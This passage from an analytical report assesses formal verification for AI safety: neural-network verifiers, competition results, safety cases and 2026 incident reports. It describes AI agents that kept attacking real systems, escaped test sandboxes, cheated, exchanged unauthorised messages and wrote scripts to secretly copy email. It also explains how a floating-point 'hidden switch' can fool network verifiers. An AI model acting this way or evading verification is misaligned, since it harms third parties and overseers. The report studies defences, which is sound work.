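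The quality of the specifications probably explains this. When Ma and colleagues had agents write specifications separately and audited them, only 56% passed. Most of those that failed described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest, as the agents' tests for `make` did. Specifications for unsuccessful fixes failed the audit 92% of the time, compared with 51% for successful fixes. A difficult problem could cause both a bad specification and a bad fix, so better specifications might not have rescued all of the unsuccessful fixes.

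Giving agents a correct formal specification raised their success rate to about 95%. Telling them only which functions to change raised it to 88.2%, so part of the gain came from that information. Agents given a correct specification in structured English, with no prover, did even better on the hidden tests, at 97.8%. On this measure, the benefit seems to come from knowing exactly what the code should do rather than from proving it, as it did for the company that built the badge reader and never finished its proofs.

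Ma and colleagues argue that proof nevertheless closes the gap left by the tests, because the English group fell to 80.0% under the stricter check and the formal group barely fell. But the two groups faced different checks. Agents attacked the English group's fixes directly, while the formal group's proofs were about a version of each fix written in the prover's language, and AI judges decided whether that version matched the real code. Running the same attack on both groups' fixes would show how much of the difference came from the proofs.

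## Proofs about trained neural networks

In SWE-Proof, a correct specification helped the agents more than the prover did, but nobody can write a correct specification for most of what a trained model does. Developers train a network to recognise stop signs because nobody can define a stop sign as a rule about the brightness of pixels. The word "owed" in a rule about refunds is just as hard to define. The proofs for compilers, kernels and permission checks each started from a written rule, so those results don't transfer directly to trained models.

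Researchers usually prove local robustness as a substitute for correctness on all inputs. They take one input, such as a photograph of a stop sign that the network classifies correctly, and try to prove that no change within a set limit alters the classification. This requires no definition of a stop sign, but it covers only near copies of that photograph. A sticker on the sign or a different camera angle will often change the image by more than this limit. And if the network misclassifies the original, a proof of robustness shows only that it misclassifies the near copies in the same way.

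### Interval bounds in a network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network decides whether the company pays a refund automatically or passes the request to a person. It receives two numbers that summarise the request, x₁ and x₂, and the company pays automatically if the output y is positive:

    h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
    h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
    y  = h₁ − h₂

For a request with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the two neurons give 1.5 and 0.5, so y is 1 and the company pays. Could a request whose inputs each differ from these by at most ε get the opposite decision?

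Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time. As *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) sets out, the lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each term with a positive weight and the highest value of each term with a negative weight. The upper bound does the reverse. With ε = 0.1:

    x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6
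    h₁ lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7
    h₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7
    y  lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4

Since y stays positive, the company would pay every request in this range. A few additions have covered infinitely many inputs.

With ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the proof fails. But the true minimum of y over this range of requests is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.3. A verifier can fix this by splitting the range of x₁ at 1 and bounding each half separately. The lower bound is then 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof. This technique, called branch and bound, can be slow because each round of splitting may double the number of pieces. With ε = 0.6, splitting cannot complete the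 proof, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.1 give y = −0.2, a counterexample.

A faster method limits how quickly the output can change. In this network, changing both inputs by up to ε never changes y by more than 2ε. Since y starts at 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can reverse the decision. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that once such a limit is known, certifying an input takes no more computation than running the network once. Training normally leaves the limit unknown, so developers must design the network to keep it known and small. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to image models with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Language models, however, depend on attention layers, which don't automatically have such a limit.

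### What the verifiers can handle

Verification researchers hold an annual competition in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which combines a refined kind of bound propagation with branch and bound, won the two latest competitions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Out of 3,373 tasks in the 2026 main track, it proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in another 1,182. The table gives its results on seven sets of tasks.

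| Property | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| A text filter gives the right answer throughout a region containing rewordings of a sentence | About 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| A collision-avoidance network for aircraft obeys written rules | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| A small vision transformer is locally robust | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
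| A traffic-sign classifier is locally robust | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| A classifier of 100 kinds of object is locally robust | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier, is locally robust | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The success rates aren't comparable between rows, because the people who proposed the tasks chose their difficulty. The vision transformer tasks excluded images on which a simple method could prove the network robust or a standard attack could fool it. Some VGG-16 tasks allowed only one pixel to change, which makes the network's size much less of an obstacle.

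The properties written for the aircraft network are closer to an ordinary specification. The network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers could write rules for whole ranges of flight conditions instead of only for inputs close to one example. This is possible when a network has a few inputs with clear meanings, but a photograph has thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually.

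Counterexamples can be as useful as proofs because they can expose weaknesses that an accuracy figure doesn't show. The traffic-sign classifiers recognised between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly, yet in 36 of 45 tasks α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that made them misclassify the sign. It could not prove that no such change existed in any of the other nine.

Even VGG-16 is thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Its method checks whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. It multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates among 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but reduced the headline success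 rate from 54% to 40%. Because the evidence for the factor comes from sampling, the method is closer to a test than to a proof. The 450 cases used 150 different samples, so by the 3/n rule up to 2% of samples could still yield a wrong certificate. Replacing one word with another would probably change the numbers representing the text by far more than the method allows.

#### Can we trust the verifier?

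A proof gate needs a verifier that never approves a false claim. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including α,β-CROWN with one, gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong. Some of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Most of one tool's 955 errors apparently came from a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples.

The count may also miss false proofs, because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be much better at this task, or some of its proofs may be wrong. Few of the 200 properties are likely to have counterexamples, so the competition can't show which explanation is right.

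The provers in the previous section produce proofs that a small separate program can check, at least in Lean. VNN-COMP doesn't require competitors to supply such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on a result has to trust the whole verifier. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code over two months, came second in the competition. None of its answers were marked wrong, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

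### Certified networks against tested ones

Researchers can try both to prove that a neural network is robust and to fool it on the same images, a comparison that is hard to make for ordinary software. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness, and accuracy under attack as the share on which a strong suite of attacks, such as AutoAttack, fails to fool the network. True robustness lies between the two, because a proof rules out every attack, while a network that withstands known attacks on an image may still be fooled by a new one.

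*CTBENCH* (2024) gives these figures for networks that read handwritten digits, where an attacker may change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range:

| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, which trains on attacked images | 99.43% | About 0% | 93.83% |
| EDAC, also designed to resist attacks | 99.51% | About 0% | 95.02% |
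| IBP, which trains for tight interval bounds | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% |
| CROWN-IBP, a refinement of IBP | 98.48% | 93.90% | 94.29% |

The EDAC network withstood slightly more attacks than either network trained for proof. "About 0%" means that a verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images. If those ten were typical, the verifier might still be able to certify up to 26% of images in that time.

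The IBP network's true robustness is between 93.80% and 94.30%, so the attacks overestimated it by at most half a point. In two results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the gaps were 0.1 and 0.4 points. This suggests that attack tests are quite accurate, at least for networks trained to be easy to verify. If they are equally accurate for EDAC, a company that insisted on proof would choose a network that fails slightly more often under attack. The IBP network would be certain to be better only if the attacks overestimated EDAC's robustness by more than 1.22 points. That is possible because a network that is hard to verify may also be hard to attack with known methods. A proof could be more valuable than the average gap implies against an adversary who may invent a better attack.

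Making a network provable can also reduce its accuracy in ordinary use. The provable IBP network misread 1.46% of unchanged digits, about three times the EDAC network's 0.49%. If attacks are rare, the extra mistakes could easily outweigh the benefit of the proof.

The cost is much larger for photographs. Ladner and colleagues list recent networks trained specifically to be certifiable, which α,β-CROWN then checked with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

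| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network in the third row misclassifies 43% of unchanged images because it was trained for provable robustness to changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Few companies could use a network with that error rate, regardless of its proven properties.

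The first two rows also suggest that a proof gate could select the wrong network. The wide network is more accurate but has fewer proofs. If every unresolved image turned out to be robust, its true robustness would be 74.61%, higher than the standard network could reach. A gate that treats "unresolved" as "unsafe" favours networks that are easy to analyse, and these may not be the ones that fail least.

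### When a proved network behaves differently on real hardware

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this rounding error to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about a trained network.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors can give a false assurance, because the deployed network may round differently. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, a common number format that can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which on parallel hardware can vary from one run to the next.

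Someone could use this to hide a switch in the refund network:

    s = 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)
    y = h₁ − h₂ − 10s

With exact arithmetic, s is 0, so the earlier proof that y stays positive still holds. On hardware that uses single precision, s is 1 and y drops from 1 to −9, which reverses the decision for every request near the original. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of their own calculations in this way, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

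Rounding errors are less of a problem with an honest developer, since accidental ones are usually tiny and matter only when y is close to zero. Requiring a safety margin would deal with most of them. The VNN-COMP organisers now face the same ambiguity near the boundary. If a tool's counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they award it full points but don't mark down another tool that claims a proof, so two tools can give opposite answers without either being penalised. However, a margin doesn't protect against a deliberately hidden switch, which matters if the gate is meant to control an untrustworthy developer or AI system. The proof would need to cover the arithmetic used in deployment, which Szász and colleagues expect to require considerably more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors can be strictly limited, as an alternative.

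### The case for provably safe AI

Despite these results, some researchers think that proof could make powerful AI safe. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that it is the only way to guarantee control over an AI more capable than people. They propose that AI tools work out what a network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program, and prove that program safe, because they don't expect anyone to verify a giant network directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a more general framework with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of safety, and a verifier that connects them. ARIA's first thesis was a plan to build such a system.

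The combined argument has four premises:

1. People can state precisely what the AI system must not do.
2. The model of the world is accurate enough that a system which is safe in the model is also safe in reality.
3. AI tools can find the proofs, and a small trusted program can check them.
4. The system that runs is the one that the proof describes.

If all four premises are true, the system is safe no matter how intelligent it becomes, because intelligence can't make a theorem false. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about the premises.

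Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, mainly disputes the assumption about the world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for proving how an AI will affect the physical world. Even with perfect rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail. A guarantee about a physical machine also needs repeated inspection, because the machine can wear out or be tampered with.

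Omohundro replied that known physics already covers everyday phenomena and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules. He also argued that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified, rather than try to verify whatever already exists. The point about physics is weak, because knowing the fundamental laws rarely allows anyone to calculate what a complicated object will do. Engineers usually measure friction; they don't derive it from particle physics. His argument about design is better. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second and must stop within one metre:

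    stopping distance = speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8)
    friction 0.30:  4 / 5.88 = 0.68 m
    friction 0.05:  4 / 0.98 = 4.1 m

A robot's designers could prove that it stops in time whenever the floor's coefficient of friction is at least 0.3. They then need only a lower limit on friction, which they can measure, rather than a complete model of the floor. The theorem doesn't apply if the robot moves onto ice, where friction is lower. Still, the proof narrows a broad question about the robot to one about floor friction, which is often progress. Finding such a number is much harder for, say, the effect of a new DNA sequence on human health.

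All 80 of the competition's quadrotor tasks were settled, but the proofs concern a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor flying in two dimensions. They don't establish how closely the network matches a real quadrotor.

Writing the specification may be even harder. An agent could send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To prove that it never will, we would need a description of every system the agent might reach, including the bugs that nobody has found. Omohundro's immediate goal is to protect computers, cryptographic keys and other infrastructure from attack by AI. This avoids much of the problem, because engineers can precisely specify much of how that infrastructure should behave. But an AI could still do harm without breaking into anything protected.

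The premise that proofs can be found and checked has the most evidence of the four, since agents can now routinely verify small programs and can verify some larger ones. But that evidence concerns conventional software, and nobody seems to have turned a large language model into an equivalent program that a prover can handle. The evidence on specifications supports narrow rules such as "this program cannot read that memory" but not a general definition of harm. Engineered devices provide some evidence that world models can be accurate within measured limits. The last premise is that the proof matches the running system. seL4 shows that engineers can get close to this for a small kernel on particular hardware, but Szász and colleagues' hidden switches are direct evidence that the match can fail for neural networks.

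### Proving the checker instead of the model

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by verifying a small checker that approves or blocks the model's actions, rather than the model itself. The permission check for refunds works this way, and so does Omohundro's proposal that an untrusted AI submit a design with a proof for a trusted program to check.

The best measured results are still those for Cedar and the helicopter's seL4 compartments, which are both conventional code. Neither barrier was used to confine an AI agent, and the studies did not isolate the effect of the proofs.

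Some checks depend on meaning, which conventional code handles badly. A company might want to block every request for harmful medical advice, however the user words it. The text filters in the VNN-COMP table are an attempt at this. There were two sets of training sentences, one about medical questions and one about users asking whether they were talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing them all, and checked whether the network would classify every point in the box correctly.

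α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 cases, and the property held in only 418 of them, or 39%. The developers had already trained the networks to resist attacks inside these boxes. The result may be less alarming than it appears, because a counterexample is a point in the box and no actual sentence may correspond to it. On the other hand, a new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and nobody has proved anything about the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

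A checker written as conventional code can be proved to enforce a rule on every possible request, but only if someone can write the rule down, as with a spending limit. A trained filter can respond to a request's meaning, but the available proofs cover only inputs close to known examples, so an agent that keeps rephrasing a request may eventually find a wording they don't cover. A company could use both, so that the proved spending limit caps financial losses when the filter makes a mistake.

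## Incident reports from AI developers

A proved barrier around an AI model prevents only losses that would otherwise have come through it. In 2026 AI developers published detailed accounts of models that broke into other people's computer systems, which allows a rough check. For each incident, we can take the developer's stated cause and ask what theorem would have excluded it and whether a simpler measure would have worked as well.

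Most of these incidents happened while developers were training or testing models, before release. A proof gate at release would have come too late to prevent them, so it would have had to come before the training run or test.

### The causes that developers gave

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude tried to break into simulated computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six of those runs, in which Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment had left it connected to the internet. Because Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, Claude took most of what it found to be part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure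 than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't do what its developers intend. But Claude's behaviour also mattered, since in four of the runs it recognised that its target was real and kept attacking.

The same month, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes. The models cheated, kept working on tasks that appeared impossible, and exchanged messages when they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI had not extended all the safeguards on its public products to its internal tests. A service that supplied software packages to the test environment had unknown flaws. OpenAI's staff also responded slowly. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled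 a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what this meant. OpenAI did not link its models to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began.

OpenAI has also described some less harmful cases. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet because of a configuration mistake. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways existing tests had not captured. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient,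 though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but is not certain.

A case involving a Google model comes from outside researchers rather than Google. In October, the firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and repeatedly ordered them never to give up, to see what they would do. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian news report, describes how about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

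### What theorem would have helped?

The table sorts these causes into five classes. The sorting is our own analysis and not the developers'.

| Case | Wrong configuration | Missing or wrong requirement | Fault in conventional software | Model behaviour | Slow human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Main | Contributed | | Contributed | Contributed |
| Hugging Face | | Contributed | Main | Main | Contributed |
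| Escape of 20 September | Main | | | Contributed | |
| Model for long tasks | | | | Main | |
| Email scripts | | | | Main, though uncertain | |
| Trajectory Labs | | Main | | Contributed | |

Model behaviour is a cause in every row, and proofs are least available for it. But a proof doesn't have to remove every cause to prevent an incident. If a model tries to attack a company but can't reach its systems, the attack fails.

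#### Wrong configuration

For Anthropic's tests, the useful theorem would have been that no machine in the test can send anything to an address outside the test. Anyone could have stated this beforehand, and Anthropic came close to doing so when it told Claude that it had no internet access. It may also have been provable. Network rules are a finite list in a simple language, so a tool can check them against every possible connection.

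However, an engineer could probably have found the open connection in a minute by trying to load a public web page from the test machine. Anthropic says that checking all routes to the internet before starting, watching the logs in real time and reading them more thoroughly afterwards could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The September escape at OpenAI is a better case for proof. A month earlier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company was tightening its network restrictions and testing them continuously. If the September run took place in one of the improved environments, a configuration mistake had survived a serious effort to find such mistakes, which is when a check that covers every route is most valuable. But the check would have caught the mistake only if the engineers had included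 the misconfigured service in their description of the network. If they had instead assumed the service was correct by putting it in the trusted base, the model would still have escaped even though the theorem was true.

#### Faults in conventional software

Ruling out the Hugging Face incident by proof would have required two theorems, one that the models could not reach the internet and one that models working on separate tasks could not exchange information. Both resemble properties that seL4's developers proved about programs on one computer, so they could have been stated formally.

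Neither was true of OpenAI's design. The package service had internet access to download software, and many agents shared it. An engineer who attempted either proof would have got stuck on that service, and might have seen the danger without completing the proof. The SHOLIS engineers found many of their faults this way.

To make the theorems hold, OpenAI could have tried to prove that the service passed on only legitimate requests, but that would have meant verifying a large product made by another company. OpenAI eventually chose to cut the connection, which is much simpler. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access.

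#### Missing or wrong requirements

OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were among those 198. A requirement to stop when a task is impossible might have helped, but nobody can specify it exactly without knowing which tasks are impossible. A limit on time or attempts is easy to specify, and an ordinary counter can enforce it.

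Trajectory Labs' researchers deliberately ordered the agents never to stop, which was a wrong requirement. A proof that the agents would always obey that order would have guaranteed that they kept probing the website.

OpenAI also did not require every internal test to run under its monitoring system. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. A simple check in the program that starts tests could block any test that has no monitor. Engineers could also prove that tests cannot start any other way, which may be worthwhile if the models themselves can start tests.

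#### Model behaviour

The obvious theorem to prove is that the model never acts beyond its authority, but nobody can yet state this precisely for a language model, let alone prove it. Measures short of proof appear to help. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT could cut that tendency by a factor of more than 100. It also turned observed failures of the model built for long tasks into new tests, and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

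Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* cites a disclosure by Anthropic that, in the company's own tests, its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would include about 150 attempts that a barrier would need to stop.

#### Slow human response

In late May, staff at OpenAI saw something odd but did not recognise its importance. Engineers could not prove that staff will recognise such signs, though they could prove that a program stops a training run if nobody answers an alert within 30 minutes.

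Faster alerts are the alternative that requires fewer resources. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. The alert on 20 September is a fairer test, since nobody knew beforehand what the model would do, but it is a single case. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored.

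### The share of losses a proof could have prevented

A guarantee of complete isolation would have stopped three of the six cases: Anthropic's tests, Hugging Face and the September escape. A simple connection test would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, which leaves two cases where proof might have helped. If OpenAI could not have proved anything useful about its package service, only the September escape remains. Proof might therefore have made the difference in one to three of the six cases.

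Six cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, three out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 88%. The share of losses may also differ from the share of cases, and none of these accounts gives a total cost for the damage. Suppose the Hugging Face incident accounted for 80% of the combined loss. Proof could then have prevented at least 80% of the loss if isolation was provable there, and at most 20% if it wasn't. The estimate of c, the share of losses that a proof covers, would then depend almost entirely on whether we judge that isolation was provable in that incident.

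The formula for the most a proof can save also starts from the risk that remains after ordinary assurance, but in the two most harmful cases the developers had left out some of the ordinary measures. Almost any additional check would look effective compared with those set-ups. The September escape comes closest to showing how much risk is left for proof to reduce when a company is paying attention. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The interruption may well have cost more than anything the model did while it had internet access.

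#### Cases that nobody has published

Developers and investigators decide which incidents become public, and these six are a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents. Inc. Russia reports that most had not been public before, and that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety.

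The published cases could make proof look more useful than it is, because companies may prefer to disclose configuration mistakes, which sound easy to fix. They could also make it look less useful, because an incident that a barrier stopped may never reach the news.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs of late May fall outside that period, so most of what we know about the slow response comes from OpenAI.

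Figures on how often AI systems run without incident are also scarce. Anthropic's review is an exception. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six involved the same scenario, and Anthropic does not say how many runs had an open connection. The rate among those runs could be far higher.

#### Would other people sort the causes the same way?

Others have also classified the causes of these incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its automatically generated entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives misconfiguration as the cause, which agrees with our table. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the consultancy IANS, emphasises incident response, whereas our table lists a slow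 response only as a contributing cause. Both readings are defensible, because removing any one of several causes might have prevented the breach.

A proper test would use independent raters with no stake in formal methods. Each would read the same accounts, with the developer's own diagnosis removed, and choose a main cause under written rules. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually correct for it with a measure called Cohen's kappa. Suppose two raters agree on 35 of 50 incidents, or 70%, and would have agreed on 30% by chance:

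    kappa = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.57, the raters would disagree often enough to change any estimate of the share of incidents that proof could prevent.

Raters who know how an incident ended might agree on the right theorem even if nobody could have stated it in advance. To test whether anyone could have, researchers could give verification engineers only the design documents from before the incident and ask which properties they would prove. They could give a second group the same documents and a day to look for problems by ordinary means. If the first group lists the property that failed and the second misses the problem, the incident counts in favour of proof.

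### Safety cases

In September 2026, after these incidents, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It did not propose a proof gate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended them to AI developers.

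For a test like Anthropic's, a safety case might argue that nobody outside the company will come to harm, on the basis of four supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | A proof about the network rules, and attempts to get out |
| If it does, an alert follows within 15 minutes | Replays of past incidents |
| Staff stop the run within another 30 minutes | Drills |
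| The model rarely attacks real systems | Behavioural tests |

A proof can provide some of the evidence, as in the first row, but the argument as a whole is not a proof. Even if all four claims are true, a model could escape and do serious damage in the 45 minutes before anyone stops it. A proof checker would reject the step from these claims to "nobody will come to harm", because it doesn't follow. Reviewers of a safety case have to notice the problem themselves, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. However, a safety case can cover questions that no theorem does, such as whether staff respond to alerts and whether the requirements were right.

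OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and that each manager should be able to veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines call for written dissents and a list of remaining risks, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

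People decide whether to open these gates, and the evidence they rely on can be wrong. That evidence includes a mandatory set of alignment tests that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model before wider internal use. David Robinson, a safety lead who left OpenAI in October, warned that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment. According to Asianet Newsable, he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that no single human error can cause a catastrophe.

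A safety case also depends on who checks it. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Experiments can make such claims more or less plausible, but nobody knows how to state them as theorems. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

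The same blogger objected earlier, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the September guidelines do not count a model's attempt as an incident if a safeguard stops it. Counting these attempts would also make incident records more useful for judging proved safeguards. If a company logged 150 escape attempts and knew that a proved barrier had stopped 149 of them, it could begin to estimate how much the barrier reduced risk.

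## How to separate the effect of proof from the effect of discipline

Such a log would show how often the barrier worked, but not whether the proof was the reason. A well-tested barrier without a proof might also have stopped 149 attempts. Most of the evidence has the same problem, because teams that used formal methods usually differed from other teams in ways that could themselves reduce failures.

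| Confounder | Example | How a trial could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Team skill | CDIS's best developers worked on the formally designed modules | Assign methods at random |
| Time spent on requirements | The badge reader's formal-methods team spent more than twice as long on them | Give a comparison group the same extra hours |
| Simpler designs | Philips's simpler components had fewer defects, though all went through the same model checker | Have a comparison group write formal specifications without proving anything |
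| Smaller code | The verified distributed systems did much less than the unverified ones | Have every group build the same kind of product |
| Larger budgets | The better badge reader took 46% more engineering time | Set equal budgets |
| Choice of suitable projects | Google chose which parts of Android to write in Rust | Choose the projects first and the methods afterwards |
| Unequal search for faults | Hydra's developers tested the unverified file systems for longer than the verified ones | Use the same testers for the same time, and don't tell them the method |

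The National Research Council describes another confounder, safety culture, which is harder to measure. Avionics software has an excellent record, but the Council doubts that some of the elaborate procedures in DO-178B, the main avionics standard, directly make the software more reliable. A demanding standard may work indirectly, by making developers cautious and weeding out less skilled engineers. One engineer told the committee that because managers in his department had to spend money on safety, they were more willing to consider better practices in general. A proof gate might benefit a company in the same way, but any other strict and expensive rule might benefit it just as much.

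### A trial with four arms

Suppose a company plans to build 200 programs like the refund function, and its usual process takes 100 hours per program. It could randomly assign each program to one of four groups, or arms.

| Arm | Usual process | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 hours | None |
| Extra effort | 100 hours | 50 hours of testing and review |
| Specification | 100 hours | 20 hours writing a formal specification, 30 hours of testing and review |
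| Proof | 100 hours | 20 hours writing a formal specification, 30 hours proving that the code meets it |

With invented results, the comparisons might look like this:

| Arms compared | Failures a year | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and extra effort | 40 and 30 | More time and attention |
| Extra effort and specification | 30 and 21 | Writing a formal specification instead of testing and reviewing for another 20 hours |
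| Specification and proof | 21 and 17 | Proving the code instead of testing and reviewing it for another 30 hours |
| Ordinary and proof | 40 and 17 | All of these together |

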